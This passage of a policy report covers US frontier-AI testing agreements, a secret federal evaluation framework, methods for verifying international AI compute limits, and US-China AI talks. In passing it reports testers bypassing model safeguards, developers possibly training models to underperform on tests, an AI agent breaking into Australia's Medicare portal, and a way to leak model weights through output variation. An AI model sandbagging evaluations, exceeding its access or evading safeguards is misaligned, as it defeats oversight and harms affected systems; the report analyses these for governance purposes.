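The Accord has one advantage over the companies' separate frameworks. Six competitors accepted the same controls on the same day, so none can easily claim that audits would put it at a disadvantage against the other five. However, no Chinese developer signed, so a company that will pause only if its Chinese rivals pause too still has the same reason not to.

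## Whether unpublished agreements help or harm trust

The White House Accord is at least public, so anyone can point out its omissions. Most of the US government's other dealings with frontier developers are closed agreements. Outsiders may know that such an arrangement exists, but they cannot read its terms or see the results. Some of this secrecy is justified, but other governments must still decide how far to trust tests they cannot examine.

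### The American testing agreements

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their main term, which gave the government access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

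On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A foreign official cannot tell from that description which tests CAISI added or dropped.

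CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That number shows the centre has experience, but not how many models did badly or whether any company changed its plans as a result.

The centre soon became less open. Unnamed people cited in a June Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing models internally.

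By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's independence matters more when its reports are secret, because outsiders then have little besides its reputation to judge them by.

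### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary process for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold.

| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure a model's hacking ability | Federal agencies, with a classified set of tests | Neither the tests nor the threshold |
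| Decide whether the model is covered | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Whatever the government or developer chooses to announce |
| Give the government access | The developer, if it agrees, for up to 30 days | The time limit, but not the detailed terms |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The government and the developer together | The general purpose, but no criteria |

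The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, who get it before the public does. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that Trump put off signing the order because he disliked parts of it and feared that it could hurt American companies competing with China. This somewhat supports the view that rivalry limits what governments will accept, although his reported remarks did not single out the 90 days.

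The process has large gaps even as written. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part.

The administration had until 1 August to write the framework that would set the terms of access. It said it had met the deadline, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that White House staff went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August.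 Companies outside the process would not be shown it.

Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The administration has therefore chosen to withhold a document it could probably release. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no release appears to have followed. A month later, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners.

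Allied governments do not know whether they could become trusted partners. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. The order describes the partners' role as promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, which could cover British power companies or only American ones.

*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria. Developers anywhere can look up how much computing power triggers the Act's heavier duties. A public threshold is easier to evade, because a company can train a model just below it, but other governments can judge whether it is sensible.

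### How the British institute differs

The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on private, voluntary access to models, but it publishes some of its results. In November 2024 it published a joint report with its American counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both institutes had tested before its release. The American testers reported getting around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both governments were willing at the time to publish an unflattering result about an American product.

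The British institute has since published a report on trends across more than 30 models. The British government has also released its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, although these are broad, non-binding statements without detailed terms for testing. Funding may partly explain the difference in openness, since public reports take staff time and CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. But a lack of funding would not explain an instruction to stop publishing.

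When the institute publishes only some results, readers do not know what it left out. It also depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing them in public. Selective publication would be worse between rival states. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. If the US government publishes bad results about Chinese models but not about American ones, officials in Beijing will probably treat its reports as advertising, even if they are accurate.

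### The case for secrecy

If a test shows that a model can break into software that hospitals use, publishing the result before anyone has fixed the software would help attackers. Detailed reports could also reveal a developer's trade secrets or make a model's weights easier to steal. The same trade-off between transparency and security limits arms inspections.

Keeping a test's questions secret can also make the test stricter. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A developer can train a model on published questions until it passes, without making it any safer.

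Secrecy may also encourage companies to be candid. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects bad publicity could refuse to take part, or provide a version of the model that doesn't let testers determine its full abilities. A former federal official told CyberScoop that companies had previously done "a lot of hand holding" during tests, explaining what they expected their models to do. The government now wants to examine the models for itself, which requires more cooperation from companies.

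Governments can also make concessions in private that they could not make in public. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. The missiles were gone by the following April. A public trade would have looked like giving up an ally's defences under threat. The secrecy helped the two rivals reach a deal, but it left Turkey's government unaware that they had bargained away part of its defences.

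Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2020) make a broader case for secrecy in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Governments often have evidence that another state is breaking the rules but will not share it, because doing so would expose their spies or their companies' commercial secrets. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can solve this problem by acting on such evidence while keeping it confidential. They tested the argument with statistics, interviews and archives in nuclear proliferation, trade, war crimes and foreign investment, and found that protecting secrets well could increase cooperation.

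The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, began to make more use of its members' intelligence after inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. In 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the agency demanded access to the sites. But relying on members' intelligence gives more influence to the states with the best spies.

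Both cases differ from CAISI's agreements in who knows the secret. The Soviet Union knew what Kennedy had promised and could check whether the missiles had left Turkey. The nuclear agency's board included many governments. CAISI's agreements are between Washington and American companies, so no foreign government has a right to see the terms or the results. Carnegie and Carson's findings support a confidential channel between governments, perhaps through the network of testing institutes, more than they support keeping other governments out.

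### What outsiders cannot tell

An outsider who sees neither the standard nor the results cannot tell a strict test from a lax one. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that American testing is strict. Suppose also that developers would delay one model in five under strict testing and one in fifty under lax testing. If CAISI announces only that it has completed ten more evaluations, the ally should still think the chance is 50%, because a lax tester could complete ten evaluations too.

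Now suppose CAISI also reveals how many of those ten models the developers delayed, and nothing else. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if testing is strict, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, if it is lax. Learning that there had been at least one delay would therefore raise the ally's estimate to 83%, while learning that there had been none would lower it to 12%. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that even a very short public summary can be informative without exposing any vulnerability.

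Secrecy therefore hurts an honest tester, which gets no credit for being strict. Economists would expect such a tester to publish something to set itself apart, and would treat silence as a bad sign. Silence is weaker evidence here because a strict tester might also keep quiet to protect secrets. But protecting secrets is a better reason to withhold the tests than to withhold an unclassified framework.

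The Federation of American Scientists raises the related problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

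Some observers think critics expect too much of the tests. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable standard to hide. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help with both offensive and defensive hacking.

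That may reassure Americans, but it would worry a rival. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American systems. An official in Beijing who learns that the NSA will receive powerful hacking models before anyone else cannot tell whether the agency is testing them or preparing to use them. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Publishing the framework would not remove this suspicion, though it could show whether the NSA had agreed to any limits on using the models it receives for testing.

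### The suspension of foreign access

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both, in the United States or abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

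Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. According to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness and did not think this justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The government later let the models return after working with Anthropic to strengthen their security.

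The most obvious lesson for allies was that their access to American models depends on decisions they have no part in. As Anthropic described it, the directive treated a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory alike. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting the security of "international partners and allies" ahead of commercial interests, but those partners had just lost access too. A government that had built Fable 5 into its public services would have had to replace it at once, with no way to judge whether the danger was serious.

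The suspension also cast doubt on private testing. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government on safety before the release, yet the government intervened three days later. The testers might have missed the weakness, or officials might have learned of it and disagreed about how much it mattered. Politics might also have played a part, because the government had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after their dispute over military use of its models. Allies had no published standard or test result to help them choose between these explanations.

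The order restricted foreigners' access to the model but did not require the US government to stop using it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to disable it for everyone. These facts weaken the more favourable reading, that Washington showed its concern about the danger by being willing to take a valuable American product off the market. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to control who had the model rather than hold back its development.

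The episode is only one case, and allied governments may have received explanations in private, but it shows that a voluntary framework can exist alongside much stronger powers. A company could decline to give the government early access under the June order, and officials could still block its foreign customers after release. Other governments would therefore need to know how American officials use export controls, as well as what the framework contains, before relying on an American model.

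### Publishing the rules without the secrets

Testers could keep their questions, attack methods and unpatched vulnerabilities private while publishing who takes part, what standard they apply and what happens when a model fails. Some American work already comes close to this. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Scale described the subjects and reported that the roughly 30 models it tested were generally about 50% accurate, but it withheld the test data so that developers could not train on it. That month CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

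The Federation of American Scientists suggests two changes to the June process. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the classified assessments before the government decided, and the government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies' money. Their approval might reassure Britain or Japan, but it would reassure China less because many of the centres work for the Pentagon.

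Companies' promises can also be partly public. The signatories of the White House Accord have since set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring their auditors, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders could use a list of the auditors' names to check whether the signatories met that deadline, even if the audits stay private.

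International law favours publishing agreements between governments, but mainly binding ones. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. This rule grew out of anger at the secret treaties made before and during the First World War. It does not cover non-binding agreements. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway built two databases containing more than 3,000 American examples, and found that the US government had not kept a central collection of such agreements or systematically reported them to Congress and the public.

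Congress partly closed this gap with a law passed in December 2022. The State Department must now report to Congress significant non-binding agreements with foreign parties and generally publish them within 120 days. This rule could cover an informal understanding on AI between Washington and another government, but it doesn't cover CAISI's agreements, because the other parties are American companies. The law also exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so the NSA could agree to share its test results with a British counterpart without the public or any other ally learning the terms.

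## Whether AI commitments can be checked without a common agreement

Governments can read each other's published AI commitments, but they still need a way to check whether others are keeping them. As the earlier game showed, good monitoring lowers the trust a government needs before restraint is worth the risk. Some researchers and engineers therefore want governments to develop these checks now, before negotiating a treaty.

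### Building the tools before the treaty

The argument for developing verification before there is an agreement is largely about time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research before anyone could use them. If a crisis suddenly made the United States and China willing to limit frontier AI, they would have few tested methods and might settle for another vague declaration. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification has helped bring about agreements in the past. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, similarly warn that governments may need the equipment before the policies it would serve are ready. Amodo makes the same argument in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI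 development*, though it is an engineering firm that builds such equipment and would gain from demand for it.

Fragmented rules hinder work on verification less than one might expect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that most rules on frontier AI raise the same technical problem. An inspector has to identify which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires. Engineers can therefore work on methods of identification before states agree on the tests.

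Working monitoring tools would also make refusals more informative. A government that turns down an untested device may simply fear espionage, but that is a weaker excuse if its own engineers have examined the device.

Most methods of checking AI commitments are hard to use because they work only inside the other side's data centres, which no government has a right to enter without consent. An inspector who gets in also needs to know what counts as a violation.

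### What developers would declare

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, propose a plan that starts with declarations. Any organisation doing "large-scale" computing, which they define as using thousands of advanced AI chips over several months, would report confidentially which chips it owned and what it had used them for. The report would include a model's weights, training data and code.

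An inspector would then have to establish four things:

- the developer really did the work it declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has left a large data centre or collection of chips out of the declarations.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade, so even perfect monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can build a secret site.

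### How the main methods would work

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they had access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites.

AI chips are relatively easy to track because their supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Finding the millions of chips already in use would be harder.

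Chips could also record how they are used. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job, certifying for instance that a particular model came from the declared code and data. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. However, a state that relied on these features would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed, made or tampered with. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

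Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of that cost, because engineers could attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, while a sensor measures something physical, such as the power a chip draws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a tamper-proof enclosure around each chip with a small processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processor could certify that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys the processor uses to sign its reports.

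The same device could enforce rules by shutting down a chip that lacked the latest update. That would make cheating harder, but a government might reasonably fear that a rival would use an update to disable its data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes could require several states' consent. They are confident that some version would work, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

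An inspector can test whether a developer's declaration about a training run is true by repeating samples of the computation. The developer keeps records from different points in the run, and the inspector picks some stretches at random, repeats them and compares the results. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, so the inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the work. A developer might still invent consistent-looking records for a run that never took place, and the inspector would need further tests to catch this.

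The inspector must also be unable to take a copy of the model. Baker and colleagues would re-run the work in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers to ensure that the results were genuine. The inspected side would control the outer room and limit what information left it, ideally to a verdict of pass or fail. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that each side could instead repeat the work on chips it trusts and compare answers under controlled conditions, so that neither would have to accept the other's hardware.

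People may notice violations that machines don't detect. Inspectors could interview staff under agreed limits, or meet them regularly in private so that anyone who wanted to report a violation could do so safely. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and so many people would be hard to keep quiet. But a government could give secret work to a much smaller group, and AI systems may soon do more of that work.

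### Combining the methods in six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange verification methods in six layers: chip features, network taps, power sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to check a whole agreement alone, so that a rival who defeated one would still face the others.

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violation would go undetected once in 64 cases. The real protection would probably be weaker, because a competent security service could intimidate whistleblowers, coach interviewees and mislead foreign spies at the same time. If those three layers always failed together, a violation would go undetected about once in 16 cases. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely" independent.

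They interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations about their verification plan. The main aim was to find errors and gaps, so the interviews are not a poll on whether verification would work. One specialist recalled that researchers had broken the protection of every hardware security module they managed to obtain. Another found it "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Several noted that the plan assumes an unusual opponent, a government that might enlist the chip designer, the factory, the data centre and the user all at once. An interviewee with manufacturing experience was more encouraging, and thought many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

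The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say anyone trying to cheat will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they found, but many of the devices do not exist yet. They also worry that careless verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. RAND released the plan as a working paper before formal peer review.

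*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concluded that states could check rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals still depended on mechanisms that did not exist at "governance grade".

### Trials and prototypes in 2026

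Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since tested one of the missing pieces, which is identifying a chip's work from its power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, they measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second, making 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could identify the type of work from the recordings. Training was particularly easy to recognise because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights. Their detector usually recognised training even when they tried to disguise it, though they do not claim to have tried every disguise.

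These results make power sensors more credible, but identifying a type of work is much easier than confirming a particular declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the harder problem, again with measurements from an H200. A rival government would need evidence from thousands of chips run together by an operator determined to fool it.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would compute hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The gateway would send only the hashes to the inspector, and the developer would keep the original data. The inspector could later ask for the data behind a few hashes and have the work repeated in a secure facility. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the inspector.

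Nobody has built the gateway yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration model in a few months. They also found that a dishonest operator could hide information in the slight variation between a language model's outputs on identical runs. They estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

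Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. An earlier demonstration involved the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Lawfare cites this demonstration as proof that verification can protect secrets, because both sides can inspect a program's code before it runs. It was a good test of the software, but because all the participants wanted it to succeed, it provides little evidence of how well the method would work against a hostile state.

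### What an inspector could see of one training run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 5 × 10²⁵ would take about 14 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws about 140 megawatts. The chip count, speed and power draw per chip are round assumptions.

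| Method | What it would show | Whose cooperation it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | A very large data centre with heavy cooling | Nobody's |
| Electricity records | About 140 megawatts for as long as the chips are busy | The utility's or the host government's |
| Power sensors on chips | Probably whether the chips are training a model or serving users | The operator's and the host government's |
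| Re-running samples | Whether the declared model, data and code are genuine | The same, plus a secure place to repeat the work |
| Interviews | What staff know about the run and its purpose | The same, for formal interviews |

An inspector could not determine the size of the run from electricity records. Two consecutive runs of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would use the same power for the same 29 days as a single run of 10²⁶. The developer could also complete the smaller run in 14 days, then claim to be serving customers while it continued training. The inspector might detect that lie with power sensors, but would still need the developer's records to tell one long run from two short ones.

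Small errors also add up. Over a year, this site could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. An inspector who accounted for 95% of them would leave about 6 × 10²⁵ unexplained, enough to hide the smaller run. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices suit rules that allow fairly wide margins of error.

### The problem of definitions

The inspector also needs to know which training runs the rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's threshold but not California's. The American federal process uses a classified test of hacking ability, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover that model.

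Treaty proposals differ even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which set a limit on training. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a proposal for a global "pause button" would ban them above 10²⁵. Two others would require a licence from 10²⁵ and ban anything above 10²⁷.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in operations | Time for the example site to reach it | Treatment of the 14-day run |
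| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | Banned |
| "Pause button" proposal | 10²⁵ | 3 days | Banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3 days | Heavier duties |
| California's law | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Outside the definition |
| Two licensing proposals | 10²⁷ for a ban | 289 days | Allowed with a licence |
| US federal process | Classified hacking test | Unknown | Unknown |

Two rules with the same compute threshold could still classify a model differently. California's rule includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a model could start below the threshold and cross it months afterwards, while MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for such later work. Limits on data-centre size have a similar problem. The example site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second but could in theory perform about 10²⁰, the cap in one of the licensing proposals, so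 whether it broke that limit might depend on which figure the inspectors used. Better sensors could not settle these disagreements, or a disagreement between two governments over what counts as "dangerous" hacking.

### What states can check alone, together or only under shared rules

A state can monitor other states through satellites, spies and commercial records without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, a classifier detected every site above that size but none below it. The example site is fourteen times that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners.

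Those figures assume that nobody is deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a government concealing one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a government acting alone would still learn more about where a rival's chips are than about how they are being used.

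Inspecting data centres from the inside requires two governments to agree, but they don't need a treaty. They could exchange lists of data centres, test the same monitoring devices or allow a few visits, as states allowed military inspections under the non-binding Stockholm Document. A narrow arrangement could start with one data centre on each side and equipment that both governments had examined. It would give them experience with the tools and perhaps some reassurance about those two sites, but no information about any others.

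Governments need a shared text to check wider claims. To show that nobody has trained a model above a certain size, they would need the same definitions of a training run and an AI chip, and a complete list of large sites. They would also need other countries to cooperate, because Taiwan and South Korea make many of the critical parts and a developer could rent chips abroad. The text would have to set out what happens when the evidence is ambiguous, for example whether the inspecting side could demand more access or a temporary shutdown.

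Such a text would not have to be legally binding, but it would have to be much more precise than the summit declarations. Fragmentation harms verification most by leaving governments without a common answer about what their instruments should detect. They can still develop those instruments under separate rules, and even test them in pairs.

The verification-first view is therefore right about research but too optimistic if it assumes negotiation can wait. Cankaya's proposal can check a declared data centre without chips that both sides trust, but it does not deal with undeclared ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the same proposal, calls the solutions for undeclared data centres "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

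### What counting computation misses

Even a complete count of large training runs would miss some of the research behind them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer would often need a larger, more visible test before relying on them.

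As developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, governments would also have to lower their thresholds. Verification would then have to cover more sites, including smaller ones, which are the hardest to find. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time for building defences, and do not expect it to hold back any particular ability forever.

Inspectors also learn little about how people use a model from the amount of computing used to train it. A stolen copy might need only a few chips to be dangerous. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would not have shown up in any count of training operations. Governments worried about such behaviour would need to test the model itself, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of these tests is still at an early stage. An inspector could prove that a result came from the right model and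 still learn little if the test was poor or the developer had trained the model to do badly on it.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research and prevent violations, including resident auditors, automated reviews of code, and searches under international warrants. Some would intrude on researchers far more than a power sensor would. They would also require governments to define which research they were forbidding, a question Scher leaves open.

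## What talks between the United States and China have settled

Inspectors cannot check a promise until governments agree on what it covers, and the United States and China are still far from agreeing. Since 2024 they have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, through which one government would warn the other of a serious event involving AI. They have not signed a joint text on any of these, and the record consists of readouts, press briefings and a television interview.

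### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which concentrated on national security and AI governance. China sent diplomats, supported by its science, industry and internet agencies. Beijing, by contrast, treated the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks.

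Each government then issued its own account of the talks. In these, the United States raised China's misuse of AI, while China objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments set no date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House stated that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Because both governments put the commitment in writing, neither can easily deny having made it.

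The commitment also required little change from either government. American nuclear policy had required human control since at least 2022, and China had no evident wish to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the AI systems that might detect an attack or advise a president how to respond. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The two countries' nuclear arms talks had already stalled, and the Lima statement did not restart them.

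### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed for about eighteen months. By the time President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, both governments had a more practical reason to resume them. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, noted that frontier models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon catch up. Criminals could use a model from either country to attack targets in both.

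Before the summit, officials considered talks on unexpected model behaviour, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source models by non-state groups, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, took part in the preparations.

On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported his statement, which gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

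Finance and trade officials had taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the change to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel. The scholars also expected the talks to lean towards export controls. This arrangement makes meetings easier to schedule, but it ties AI safety to trade. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be arguing about tariffs.

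### Two texts from September

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. ThePrint quoted Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that the Chinese side had worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The worry is reasonable, because an American AI agent might enter the Chinese government's networks by accident.

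After the visit, each government published a list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

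| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
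| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Does not mention any such agreement |

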